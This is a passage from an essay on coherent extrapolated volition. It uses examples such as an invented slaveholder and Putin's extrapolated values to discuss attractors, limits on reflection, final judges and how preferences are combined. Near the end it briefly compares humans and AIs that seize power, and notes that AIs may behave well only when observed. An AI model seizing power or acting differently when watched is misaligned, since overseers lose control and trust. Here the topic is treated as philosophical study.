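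Another commenter imagined children who foresee that they will come to care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve the "problem of growing up". Armstrong answered that his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, had discussed whether it would be right to create beings with adult intelligence and children's preferences.

Gloor goes too far in ignoring where the steps end. If someone shows you a proof that 1 equals 2, you can be sure it contains a mistake before you find it. If a series of steps ends in a plan to destroy all life, that is similarly strong evidence of a mistake somewhere. But the eighteenth-century man felt just as sure about women. Any rule that lets people reject a series of arguments because they dislike the conclusion will sometimes protect them from madness, but it will also sometimes stop them from learning.

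### A test that only looks at the end

Armstrong returned to the problem in 2015 with *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, which concerns reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until everything fits together. People looking for this equilibrium stop when their morality is consistent and they no longer feel any urge to change it. They start from their original values but don't have to still hold them when they stop. A saint would meet these conditions, and so would Armstrong 7 if he were content with his plan.

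Armstrong argues that errors make this more dangerous. A process that stays in any stable state it reaches can easily settle in one by mistake. Suppose the woman values both individual freedom and the survival of traditional cultures, which often conflict and are hard to balance. If she drops one at any point, her task becomes much easier, and nothing in her remaining values will remind her of what she lost. She might also become so attracted to some possible future that she overrides all her objections to it.

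The chance that a person still holds an important value after many rounds of reflection can depend heavily on whether a lost value can return. Suppose each round carries a 2% risk of dropping the value. If a dropped value never comes back, the chance that it survives 50 rounds is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If each round also gives a missing value a 10% chance of returning, the chance that the person holds it after 50 rounds is about 83%, and further rounds hardly change that figure.

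Values can also disappear without any inconsistency. A commenter on the 2015 post observed that Westerners have mostly stopped honouring their ancestors. Honouring them fitted reasonably well with Westerners' other values, but it was expensive, and the ancestors couldn't object when it stopped. Few people now miss the practice, which we should expect if it wasn't worth keeping, but also if it was and people can no longer see why.

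In *Values determined by "stopping" properties* (2018), Armstrong extends the argument to any process with a "local" stopping rule, one that considers only the state where the process stops. He compares such a process to a game in which two greedy, short-sighted players keep undercutting each other for a small immediate gain until both have lost nearly everything. His other examples are the lotus-eaters, who live in a pleasant stupor and don't want to wake, and uploaded human minds that compete by giving up more and more of themselves until nobody is left to object.

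A commenter pointed out that stability isn't what makes these futures bad, since a civilisation that swung forever between stupor and self-destruction would be about as bad as one that settled into either. This doesn't undermine Armstrong's argument. He objects that the procedure checks only for reflective stability, and values can be stable whether they are good or terrible.

### Consistent at what price?

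Dropping a value is an easy way to make a morality consistent. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, worries that it may be impossible to make human values consistent without sacrificing something central to them.

His example starts with a future in which everyone lies in bed on life support while electrodes stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. He thinks nearly everyone rejects this because such people would have nothing to strive for. In a second future, F1, people do have something to strive for, so they must lack something. F2 is the same except that they have what they were striving for. F2 must be better, or it wouldn't have been worth striving for. If F2 still leaves something to strive for, F3 will be better again, and the series may soon return to the beds and electrodes. In that case, no future would satisfy us, whatever a superintelligent AI could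 offer.

The weak point is the claim that F2 must be better. A mountaineer wants to reach the summit, but she doesn't want a helicopter to put her there. A commenter on Haggstrom's post similarly suggested that the good is the whole sequence of choosing a goal, meeting unexpected obstacles and overcoming them. This answers the example fairly well, though the commenter also warned that a more complicated account of the good would be harder to give to an AI. Haggstrom doesn't know how serious his example is, and suspects that if it fails, there may be some other contradiction that nobody can avoid.

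The example does show how improvements can go in a circle. Someone may prefer F2 to F1, F3 to F2 and the electrodes to F3, yet prefer F1 to the electrodes when she compares them directly. A procedure that requires a consistent ranking must overrule at least one of these four preferences. She gets the electrodes if it overrules the last, but can keep a life of striving if it overrules her preference for F2 over F1. Either change makes her preferences consistent, so the designer needs some other reason to choose between them.

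### Three rules on a line

Numbers can make it easier to see how much a result depends on the starting point. Suppose x measures a person's values on some question, and all humans start between −0.2 and 0.2. Each round of idealisation turns x into a new number, x'.

Under the rule x' = x, everyone stays where they are. The other two rules, shown below, move nearly everyone out of the human range.

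| Rule | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x' = 0.5x + 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| x' = 0.5x + 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| x' = 1.5x − 0.5x³ | −0.2 | −0.30 | −0.61 | −1 |
| x' = 1.5x − 0.5x³ | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1 |

Under x' = 0.5x + 0.25, each round halves a person's distance from 0.5, because x' − 0.5 = 0.5(x − 0.5). This makes 0.5 an attractor, a state that a repeated process moves towards from many starting points and then stays in. Everybody ends at 0.5, and so would a creature that started at −40, because the rule alone fixes the end point. If the designer replaced 0.25 with zero, everyone would agree on zero instead. Somebody who saw only the agreement might wrongly conclude that the process had revealed what humans wanted all along.

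Under x' = 1.5x − 0.5x³, people who start above zero end at 1 and people who start below it end at −1. Someone at exactly zero stays there, but zero isn't an attractor, because any small push moves them away from it. Two people who start at 0.01 and −0.01 are almost as far apart as possible after 14 rounds. The starting point affects the result only through its sign, and people who start near zero, but not exactly at it, end up far from where they began.

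Agreement at the end therefore doesn't show whether a result is human or alien. People can all agree on a result that is human, since under the altered rule everyone would agree on zero, which is in the middle of the human range. Running the same procedure on Ruth and a dog would again help to show where the agreement came from.

In a comment under his own story, Armstrong made the related point that if the set of attractors is small, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do. One reply was that perhaps objective morality exists. This is a reasonable answer, though a limited one. Children start with different guesses about seven times eight and end up agreeing on 56, and we don't object that the rules of multiplication have overridden their guesses.

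Armstrong then imagined ten trillion starting points and a thousand attractors. He thought this would rule out an objective morality and show that the process was flawed. Another commenter saw no flaw, because most searches for a best answer have far fewer acceptable endings than possible starting points. A third said Armstrong was probably worried that there were several attractors, and a fourth suggested that morality might allow several correct answers. The objectors seem right that a small number of endings proves nothing by itself. But if the endings contradict one another, someone who reaches one needs a reason to trust it over the rest, and having stopped changing her mind doesn't give her that reason.

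### A sincere slaveholder

A designer could try to prevent disasters by limiting the procedure. The drawbacks of such limits can be seen in the case of Amos, an invented planter of 1820 who sincerely believes that slavery is right. His belief depends partly on factual errors, such as thinking that the people he owns feel less pain than he does. But he also thinks that some people are born to serve, and that view doesn't depend on factual errors. He loves his family and despises cheats.

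Suppose reflection would take Amos through five steps. He stops selling children away from their parents, then lets the people he owns learn to read, then lets them buy their freedom, then frees them all, and finally comes to regard them as his equals. A good limit would stop Armstrong before he destroyed all life but still let Amos free people.

### Asking the original person

Armstrong wants his initial values to dominate if they conflict badly with later ones. A commenter described one way to do this. Before the AI revises its picture of your values, it predicts every later revision that would follow, and it makes the first one only if you would accept all the consequences now. This would block the path to Armstrong 7 at the first step. But the commenter also recognised that a profound racist would never accept a non-racist version of his values. Amos would likewise refuse the first step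 if he were shown his equal and penniless future self.

A gentler version would let the later self argue with the original and stop at the last stage the original found convincing. Armstrong 1 might be persuaded to care more about animals but not about rocks. Another commenter asked how the AI would tell persuasion from hypnosis or clever manipulation. The proposer answered that neither side would be allowed to use arguments that the other, knowing all the facts, would call manipulation. But someone has to decide which facts Amos needs, and an AI that already knew exactly which facts were morally relevant would have little need for CEV.

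The argument would probably correct what Amos believes about pain. It might not change his belief that some people are born to serve, so the procedure could leave him a slaveholder. The proposer accepted that a racist could likewise remain racist. That is easier to accept when the racist's preferences affect only himself, but Amos's preferences decide how dozens of other people live.

### Staying close to the start

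Alexander suggests that Gandhi build a fence by swearing to take only five pills, or by giving his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls the five-pill limit a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as special so they can hold to it. The limit has to bind the later Gandhi against his will, because 95%-Gandhi would like to move it to 90%.

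The commenter who described the veto also suggested limiting CEV to two or three steps, a cap the extrapolated person could later raise or lower. A cap of three stops Armstrong at the point where he cares equally about every creature that can feel, which is unusual but not catastrophic. It stops Amos at the point where he lets people buy their freedom but still owns everyone who can't pay. Letting the extrapolated person raise the cap would help Amos, but it would also let 95%-Gandhi move his fence. The number of steps also depends partly on how they are described, since Amos could free forty people in one step or in forty.

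Armstrong prefers a penalty that grows with distance from the starting point. He thinks we can tell roughly how far other values are from ours, even though human values have no exact definition. Paperclip-makers are very far away, beings who care only about money are quite far, and recognisable humans doing recognisably human things are much closer.

A commenter objected that far away isn't the same as bad. He wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced literature, democracy and even the human species with something he couldn't understand, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. Armstrong replied with a measure that depends on what a person would lose. If U is your present values and V is some other set, the distance from U to V is

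d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U),

where E_U(U) is how well the world scores by your values when someone with your values runs it, and E_V(U) is how well it scores by your values when someone with values V runs it. The measure isn't symmetrical. Someone who wants a single garden loses nothing if a person who wants gardens everywhere takes over, but the opposite change could cost a great deal.

The measure handles the commenter's descendants very well, because their strange tastes make the world only slightly worse by his standards. But suppose that Amos gives 10 points to a world run by his own values, 9 to one run by a slightly greedier planter, and 2 to one run by an abolitionist. The planter is then at distance 1 and the abolitionist at distance 8. Any penalty on distance strong enough to keep Amos from adopting values that he now considers very bad will push him towards the greedier planter's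 values.

Armstrong also says that if a destination is good, we should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. Amos could not have recognised a good destination as acceptable, although the people he owned could have told him at once that it was. A penalty for distance from Amos gives their opinion no weight.

A commenter on the 2015 post proposed a complexity limit that would stop people from resolving conflicts between values by simplifying their morality. Armstrong recalled once suggesting a similar requirement, that the results be about as complex as human values. Such a limit would probably exclude Armstrong 6, since "value everything" is a very short rule. It might also discourage people from dropping a value just to save effort.

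Another participant replied that people would also simplify their morality by giving up separate rules for different races. Amos has one set of duties to white people and another to black people, with exceptions for favourite servants, and equality would replace these rules with simpler ones. His values might become more complex in other ways, for example through friendships with people he had never thought of as friends. But the limit concerns only how much detail his values contain, so he could satisfy it just as well by inventing more racial distinctions.

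### Trial changes

A procedure could instead test each change and undo it if it turned out badly. One commenter on Armstrong's story proposed that Armstrong 1 approve Armstrong 2 before anything else happened, and that nobody ever delete Armstrong 1. Keeping him would preserve a record of values that later versions had dropped, so those values might return.

A trial works best when a bad change shows its effects quickly. After one murder pill, Gandhi behaves almost exactly as he did before, so he passes his trial, and the next Gandhi does too. A designer could reduce the problem by comparing each new version with the original instead of the version just before it.

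Someone must also decide when to undo a change, since Armstrong 7 won't ask for it. A commenter on the 2015 post hoped that people in a bad but attractive world would notice that it conflicted with their earlier values and restart the search. Armstrong answered that humans are very easy to seduce and that some AIs might be too. That leaves the problem of defining a legitimate change.

If the original person decides, trials resemble a veto by someone better informed. Suppose a copy of Amos spends a year farming without slaves and keeps a diary, which the original then reads. The diary might affect him more than any argument, because its author is so like him. But he might also conclude that the year had corrupted his copy, and undo the change.

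### A final judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Thomas Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* (2023), considers versions in which the judge is an extrapolated person. Designers would then have to choose a second extrapolation procedure, which could fail in the same way as the one it was meant to check.

In one of his examples, designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, and produce a being that differs from Steve in some important way. The being knows it isn't derived from a human and feels it has no right to interfere with a plan humans started, so it lets a terrible one go ahead. Steve doesn't object either, because he hasn't noticed the plan's flaw.

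Designers might guard against this by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. Cederborg's counterexample is Dave, a possible result of extrapolating Steve who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. The requirement strongly favours minds like this. Perhaps every reasonable version of Steve would distrust a procedure that favours such minds, and so would fail the requirement. The procedure would then choose Dave to represent Steve because Steve dislikes minds like Dave.

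The AI wouldn't intervene, because the procedure defines its goal and the AI has no separate standard for judging that goal wrong. Designers also can't simply extrapolate the judge until he understands the problem. Cederborg argues that there is no objectively correct answer to how far to extrapolate him, and that the designers might have had good reason to leave out an insight that made the judge incomprehensible to Steve.

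A working judge can also fail because sensible people who fear a rival project may decide it is faulty and disconnect it if it keeps saying no. Cederborg doesn't oppose having a judge, but compares it to a seat belt, which is dangerous only to a driver who thinks it makes him invulnerable.

Using an ordinary person as the judge, with no extrapolation, would avoid the trouble with Dave, and that person could probably recognise the destruction of all life as a bad outcome. But Amos, as the judge, would reject a world without slavery. A judge alive today would almost certainly be right about slavery but might be just as wrong about something else.

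### Fixed standards, or no extrapolation

All these limits depend on somebody's approval or on distance from a starting point. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose minimum standards that depend on neither. They propose that an AI should aim at competence, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. Each standard has an outside test: accuracy is checked against facts, competence against results, honesty by whether the AI's statements match its own estimates, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally. They would forbid well-meant deception even if idealised humanity came to approve of it.

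Accuracy would help with Amos, since the AI couldn't agree that the people he owns feel less pain. Lawfulness would help much less, because a court can enforce a slave code very predictably, and Kazeev and Phan say they don't claim every statute is just. They let an AI refuse lawful requests that would cause harm, but they don't state in their four standards that slavery is a harm.

Kazeev and Phan also describe a wide range of legitimate disagreements, in which no outside test makes one side plainly correct and neither side violates the standards. Once Amos has given up his false beliefs, his view that some people are born to serve seems to fall within this range. They surely don't intend this, because they expect their commitments to keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation. To exclude Amos's view, they would need to add a moral standard, such as a rule that nobody may own another person.

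That standard would be excellent, and it would work on Amos however he reasoned. Designers can write it now because the argument about slavery is over. Planters writing minimum standards in 1820 would more likely have protected slave ownership, and a fixed rule would have preserved that error after most people had abandoned it.

The simplest limit is not to extrapolate at all, which is the rule x' = x. This keeps everybody inside the human range, but it also leaves Amos with his mistakes about pain. Under the same rule, a man who asks for a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin would be given the petrol. Armstrong is suspicious of extrapolation, but he doesn't think we can simply use people's current values, because people have never thought carefully about most situations and their values change with experience.

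People could still revise their values through experience. One commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* wrote that businesses find new opportunities by doing business, which limits how useful planning is, and that values based on experience are similarly hard to extrapolate. Another wanted people to develop their values at their own pace, within ethical boundaries. This would give Amos time to meet free black farmers and perhaps change his mind, but the people he owns would remain enslaved in the meantime. They wouldn't have to wait if the boundaries ruled out slavery from the start, but those boundaries could not have come from Amos's own values.

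## Would different people end up wanting similar things?

Suppose that after reflection Amos remains a slaveholder, but his neighbour becomes an abolitionist. Both could still be within the range of human values, yet each would think the other's ideal world terrible. If a powerful AI acted on one person's idealised preferences, everyone else would have reason to ask how much those preferences might differ from their own.

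In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith takes a common argument for fearing AI and applies it to people. If slightly wrong values would ruin a strongly optimised future, each of us should apparently dread a future optimised for anyone else's values, since people's values also differ slightly. The "atheism" in the title is a lack of trust. Yudkowsky doesn't trust AIs with the future but has some trust in human values, and Carlsmith imagines someone who trusts only their own.

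Carlsmith has friends who would be happy to replay the best experience forever or to live inside convincing illusions, two of the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If they still felt that way on reflection, Yudkowsky should fear their ideal world about as much as he fears a universe full of paperclips.

Very similar people can also want opposite things. A classical utilitarian wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while a negative utilitarian wants only to minimise suffering. They may think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Selfish people can be enemies even if they want the same kinds of things, because each wants them for themselves.

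Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect an AI's values to drift because they think its mind will be a tangle of parts, and its final goals will depend on the details of how it settles conflicts between them. They also argue that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a mistaken goal. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans. He calls the idea that people would converge anyway a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

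Carlsmith also applies the argument to your own future self. A book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion might change your values a little, so by this argument you shouldn't trust yourself next week either. He rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. Since the conclusion is so hard to believe, one of the premises is probably wrong, most likely the idea that any small difference in values is enough to ruin the future.

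### When does a small difference matter?

Suppose Bob and Sally each score a million possible futures. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9, so they agree closely but not perfectly. Bob's favourite future will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above his average score. On Sally's scores, it will be about 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.4 standard deviations above average, and she would score only about six of the million futures higher. Even with a correlation of 0.5, she can expect to prefer Bob's favourite to 99% of the others.

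Bob's power is therefore no threat to Sally as long as their scores stay correlated among the futures that Bob likes most. It becomes a threat if they agree only about familiar futures and Bob's favourite is a very strange one. His high score is then no evidence that she would like that future, so she can expect it to be no better for her than an average strange future, perhaps with nobody alive in it. Carlsmith describes the argument for fragility this way, and says its supporters still need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

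He quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city but end in different distant suburbs. At the extremes, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing God's praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. But most utilitarians offered such a universe would probably see it as a reason to change their theory, so people may agree more than their theories do.

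Caring about what other people want also keeps the scores correlated. For example, a father who finds football dull may still drive his daughter to every match.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that if powerful strangers with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. He doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people, even though he would have a larger share of the power. This seems right, but on Earth people need to trade and nobody can rearrange the galaxies. Carlsmith says that our way of living together depends on never having to find out what each of us would do with unlimited power. He concludes that the problem is partly about the balance of power, but that sharing power among many agents isn't enough if they all want something like staples or drawing pins.

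### A dictator with nothing to fear

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka considers someone many people would hate to see in charge. He asks what Putin would do if he had everything he wanted, could learn any fact, could make himself wiser, and no longer had to defend his position. Strictly, CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) combines many people's wishes, but the post considers only Putin's. Habryka says he chose Putin partly because of a joke, and most of his argument would apply to any ruthless leader.

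Habryka thinks that rulers are cruel mainly because they need to be. A dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy their loyalty, crush his rivals and fake elections, whether or not he wants to. If nobody could overthrow him, he would have no reason to keep doing these things. He might still want admiration, but people wouldn't have to suffer to give it to him. Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate how evil foreign leaders are, and that reaching the top requires competence much more than evil. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which means that about one person in ten would be at least as bad.

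Several commenters doubted that a ruler could drop his methods so easily. One argued that Stalin's paranoia was part of his competence, because it was how he prevented coups. Another thought that people often start doing something out of necessity and come to value it for its own sake. Habryka replied that careful reflection should undo this, because people get bored, imagine alternatives, and try not to let accidents decide what they want. That is probably true of some habits. But a man who saved every penny when he was poor may enjoy being stingy when he is rich, and may see no reason to change.

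Kaj Sotala observed that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal once the checks on their power disappeared. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that cruelty is only a means to other ends. These men still had rivals to fear, or believed they did, and no ruler has ever been as safe as the one Habryka imagines.

Complete safety would also remove some reasons to be kind. Another commenter noted that even a dictator now needs most of his people to be healthy enough to work and fight. If AI did all the work, he could let them starve without losing anything. Habryka's case therefore depends on the ruler having at least a little real concern for others, which Habryka thinks nearly everyone has.

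### People who enjoy it

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected that many people like having power over others and get a different pleasure from terrorising them than from being admired. Some people also like having a group that everyone is allowed to treat cruelly. Such people might want their ideal world to include victims. Sotala mentioned people who post flashing images on forums for epileptics because they find it funny.

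One commenter suggested that a sadist really wants a feeling, which an AI could supply without a victim. Habryka disagreed, because the same reasoning would turn every preference into a wish for some feeling. Parents go on looking after their children even when it makes them miserable, so they must want more than the pleasure of it. The first commenter then proposed testing whether someone would still want a thing if it stopped feeling good. Most people would give up watching films, but not looking after their children. He thought that lording it over others was more like watching films, but he wasn't sure enough to risk the world on it.

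He was right not to. A man who enjoys frightening people may care whether they are really frightened, just as a woman may care whether her husband really loves her. An AI that offered either of them a convincing illusion would be giving them something they didn't want.

### Punishment without a god

Ruthenis also mentioned religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka expects very few people to keep false beliefs about important matters once they know everything. If there is no God, a zealot who wants sinners to suffer only because he thinks God demands it should stop wanting it.

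But he may also have come to see their suffering as part of a just world, and then his wish for hell could outlast his religion, just as Fred's wish to be rid of hatred was supposed to survive the loss of his belief in celestial beings. Plenty of people with no religion think the worst criminals deserve to suffer even if it does nobody any good.

The commenters also argued about how many fanatics there are. Some cited an estimate of more than 500 million worldwide, including 200 to 250 million Christians, based mainly on support for ideological violence. Habryka objected that this was far too high as a count of people who would defend their beliefs whatever the evidence, since most fanatics become milder when the people around them do. His objection is a good one, but it implies that an extrapolated zealot's convictions will depend on the company the designer gives him.

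### Does cruelty grow with power?

Habryka accepts that some rulers would keep an enemy, or even thousands of enemies, in torment forever. He thinks this torment would still be a small part of a very large and mostly happy universe, because someone who hates particular people usually has no obvious reason to create new victims, such as a trillion copies of a rival.

Sotala replied that obsessive hatred doesn't work like that. Such a man can't bear that his rival isn't suffering more, and once the rival's pain reaches its limit, he can add to it only by making copies. Habryka thought this sounded like a compulsion, which a person would want to lose on reflection. Sotala agreed that some people would, but said that others would already be driven by the hatred when they reflected. They would see that giving it up would mean less pain for the rival, so they would take care to keep it. Such a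 man would fully approve of every change to himself, so asking for his endorsement at each step wouldn't help.

Habryka also considers suffering that nobody wants, like the suffering of farm animals today. He thinks that a civilisation with very advanced technology would avoid it without trying to. The best way to produce meat is probably to grow muscle and fat cells without a cow, and the best mind for any job probably has no capacity for pain, because pain evolved for other purposes. If some efficient process did involve suffering, a ruler who cared even very slightly would choose another one.

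A commenter noticed that Habryka applies this reasoning only to bad things. If a ruler's perfect servants would have no inner lives, because he doesn't care about the full complexity of their experience, it isn't clear why the happy people he creates would have them. Habryka could reply that people only use servants, but they love their friends and want them to be real. This distinction is reasonable, but someone who enjoys frightening people also wants his victims to be real. Habryka grants that an active taste for torture would make his case much harder, and puts the chance that Putin has one at around 3%.

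Another commenter described a more ordinary danger, that someone might love wild nature and want a great deal of it but care little about the animals in it. Better technology wouldn't remove the animals' suffering, because this person wouldn't want an artificial forest full of painless robots. Many kind people have roughly this attitude to nature today, so the problem isn't confined to dictators.

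### A ruler who wants very little

The universe could also go to waste if its ruler had small ambitions. Ruthenis imagines a selfish man who stores nearly all available resources to prolong his own life. He keeps only a small society around him, whose members live and die as he pleases, and there would be no vast happy civilisation to outweigh their misery.

Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and wants their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe. The arithmetic works if each generation is larger than the last. A family of ten that doubled every century would pass a billion in about 2,700 years. But plenty of people want only two children, and a couple can want grandchildren without wanting their descendants to settle other galaxies. A selfish ruler could also have a large family and forbid everyone else to have one.

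Some people who are neither cruel nor selfish might also produce a future that others would find terrible. Someone who is sure that death gives life its meaning could make everyone mortal forever. Someone who hates suffering enough might decide it would be best if nobody existed. Both could be acting on considered views they had held for years, so more reflection might not change their minds.

### Fixing values before examining them

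Habryka assumes that a ruler would reflect. Zach Stein-Perlman thinks it more likely that he wouldn't, since people dislike changing their minds and might ignore an AI that told them they were wrong. Habryka finds this hard to believe of a competent man with centuries ahead of him. He thinks such a man would understand the advantages of being more intelligent and would have to work hard to stay the same for so long.

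But he could become much more intelligent without examining his values. He might even protect them from change so that he would keep pursuing what he wants now. A devout person could do this to keep their faith.

What people end up wanting could depend crucially on whether they learn more before or after they gain the power to edit their own minds. Suppose Viktor hates the people across the river because he blames them for his town's poverty. If he first learns enough economics, he will discover that they had nothing to do with it, and his hatred may fade. If he first gains the power to edit his mind, he may worry that learning will make him soft on his enemies, and so make his hatred permanent. He would then learn the same facts and go on hating them.

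If Viktor hated them only because he blamed them, protecting that hatred while discarding the reason for it would be a mistake by his own standards, and a trustworthy AI would tell him so. But he may not know whether his hatred depends on the blame, and he might forbid the AI to raise the question. Protecting one's values isn't always foolish either, since many decent people would think it sensible to have some safeguard against becoming torturers. An idealisation could require people to gain knowledge before they edit themselves. This would probably save Viktor from his mistake, but the rule comes from the designer, and Viktor might have refused it.

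### How many people are like this?

Much of the disagreement depends on how common lasting cruelty is. Habryka says that whenever he has looked into research on psychopathy, he has found the evidence for people wholly indifferent to others disappointing. He suspects researchers want to find a separate class of evil people, whereas most biological traits vary by degree.

Steven Byrnes replied that differences of degree are not reassuring, because concern for another person can range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in their pain, and some people may be at the far end. Another commenter pointed to prosecutions of people who blackmail children online, in which the offenders tell each other how much they enjoy it. These cases show that extreme sadists exist, but not how common they are. The same commenter guessed that about 3% of people have unusually blunted emotions, but people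 who feel little emotion don't necessarily enjoy hurting others.

A commenter gave two reasons why evolution could preserve deep differences of this kind, even though the argument from shared nature might seem to rule them out. First, some traits are an advantage only while they are rare. Few people who have never met a psychopath know how to deal with one, but if psychopaths became common, others would learn to recognise them and shut them out. Second, everyone could inherit the same mental machinery with a switch in it that different childhoods set differently. Humans would then share a complex adaptation but not the values it produces.

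To estimate the chance that a ruler is cruel, we would need to know how many people are cruel and how much more likely they are than others to gain power. The table gives this chance for some invented figures.

| Share of all people who would stay cruel after reflection | Twice as likely as others to gain power | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |

Habryka's confidence of more than 90% about Putin is roughly compatible with the first three of these four results, but not with the last. He has some reason to prefer the left-hand column, because someone who loves hurting people will often make enemies that a merely ambitious person would avoid making. On the other hand, people climbing to power get many chances to advance by hurting someone, and kind people will turn down some of those chances.

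Counting the people who are cruel today would also be a poor way to predict who would stay cruel. Another commenter thinks that much hatred comes from fear, low self-worth or misunderstanding, and that wisdom might move many people towards kindness. That would make kindness an attractor, at least for some starting points and some ways of becoming wiser. The commenter admits that the outcome probably depends on which kinds of understanding grow, how much, and in what order. Others expect reflection to make some people worse, such as narcissists who find it painful and seek more and more praise instead.

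### Ancient Romans

People from distant periods may differ more than contemporaries do. A contributor to the forum discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* notes that the present is good by its own standards, not those of the ancient Romans, because the Romans couldn't lock in their values. Most people today would be very glad they couldn't, since Rome might otherwise have kept slavery and gladiatorial games permanently.

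This is a strong argument against preserving a society's present values, but it is weaker evidence about idealised ones. Conquest, migration and a new religion all changed Roman values, and none of these is much like one Roman thinking carefully for a long time. A conquered people's descendants may adopt the conquerors' values, but that is no evidence that the conquered people would have reached those values by reflection. So the fact that modern Italians reject slavery doesn't show that an idealised Roman would.

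An idealised Roman might instead end up wanting a refined version of what he already admired. A commenter on Habryka's post suggested that ancient Greeks might, even on reflection, want to die gloriously in battle. That wish would be recognisably human, but most people now would hate living in a world designed around it.

The answer also depends on which parts of the Roman's mind the designer chooses to extrapolate. Another commenter compared human decision-making to a template that genes, culture and events fill in differently for each person. If the procedure extrapolates only the template, a Roman and a modern Italian will get the same result, but only because the designer has left out everything they disagree about. If it also extrapolates what has been filled in, the two may never agree.

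### Better than what?

Habryka claims less than his title might suggest. He argues only that a bad man's extrapolated wishes would probably turn out better than a random animal's or a present-day chatbot's, and better than a universe with nobody in it. He uses this to argue against people who would rather take a large risk of losing control of AI than let a rival country build it first. He allows that people may diverge radically as they reflect, and he would much rather extrapolate himself than Putin. He also wants many people's values to have a say, and doesn't want to reward whoever races fastest to control the future.

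That choice depends on how bad the bad outcomes would be, as well as how likely they are. If an empty universe is worth 0 and a good future is worth 1, a ruler with a 90% chance of producing the good future and a 10% chance of producing one worth −k is better than the empty universe only if k is less than 9. Ruthenis thinks the bad futures would be very bad, and would prefer extinction to giving Putin such power. Another commenter would prefer no future to a new paradise in which one person suffers the longest torture physically possible.

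Habryka finds that view confused. He asks whether you would refuse a wonderful life because it included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Most people wouldn't, but as his critic replied, the comparison assumes that endless torture is no worse than the same amount of pain in separate instants. It also treats pain and happiness in different people as if they belonged to one life, when the person in torment gets nothing from everyone else's happiness.

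The comparison with AI is uncertain too. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to train AIs to be helpful and honest, so an average AI might be kinder than an average person. But an AI that seizes power is not average, because its training has plainly failed in some way, and a person who seizes power is unlikely to be average either.

Suppose we score the values of humans and AIs, with higher scores being better, and only those who score below 30 would seize power. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. AI scores follow one with a higher mean, 60, but a standard deviation of 30, because we know much less about what AIs will value. The humans who seize power then score about 26 on average, and the AIs about 14. In this example, a human who seizes power is a better choice than an AI that does, even though the average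 AI has better values than the average human.

These numbers are invented, and the cut-off is too simple. Whether someone seizes power probably depends more on their respect for rules than on what they would do with the world afterwards, and an AI could have excellent aims but no respect for rules. A person can also bear a grudge and want to hurt people, while an AI with strange goals might have no interest in hurting anyone. So someone who mainly fears an empty universe has more reason to choose the human than someone who mainly fears torture.

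A commenter on the post argued that the choice will look different by the time someone has to make it. If researchers can build an AI that reliably carries out a ruler's intentions, they will have learned a great deal about giving AIs good values, but nothing new about rulers. He would then hand control to the AI they had tested most thoroughly. He may well be right that they would know more about the AI, if their tests could distinguish good values from good behaviour under observation. They would also have to persuade the ruler to give it control.

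## Does combining many people's idealised preferences keep the result human?

CEV extrapolates everyone's preferences and combines the results, instead of trusting one ruler. But even if every person's extrapolated preferences are human, the combination may be something nobody wants. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are choosing a future. Ann wants people to stop ageing, go on having children and settle other planets. Ben wants people to stop ageing, have no more children and stay on Earth. Cleo wants people to stay on Earth and have children, but to grow old and die as they do now. If the three vote on each question separately, majorities will choose to end ageing, have children and stay on Earth. The planet would then grow more crowded for ever, which all three would hate.

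They could vote on whole futures instead, but the majority preferences might form a cycle. Two voters might prefer Ann's future to Ben's, two might prefer Ben's to Cleo's, and two might prefer Cleo's to Ann's. The winner would then depend on which pair of futures they voted on first.

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) argues that humanity has no will of its own for a rule for combining preferences to discover. One woman already wants things before any procedure extrapolates her wishes, and she can object to a bad extrapolation, but nobody can speak for eight billion people who disagree even about how to settle disagreements. Each rule for combining their wishes creates a different "group" with different wants. Cederborg compares a group's members to the cells of a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer and let his body die. An AI that correctly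 does what the man wants will kill all his cells, and an AI that correctly does what a group wants may be just as bad for its members.

A person and a group differ less than this suggests, because one person can also have conflicting wishes, as the smoker does. A forum commenter went further and described a person as a shifting coalition, which would make extrapolating one person much like extrapolating a crowd. But groups still differ in that a majority doesn't have to live with what it does to a minority, while the smoker has to live with the outcome whichever wish prevails.

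### Acting only where everyone agrees

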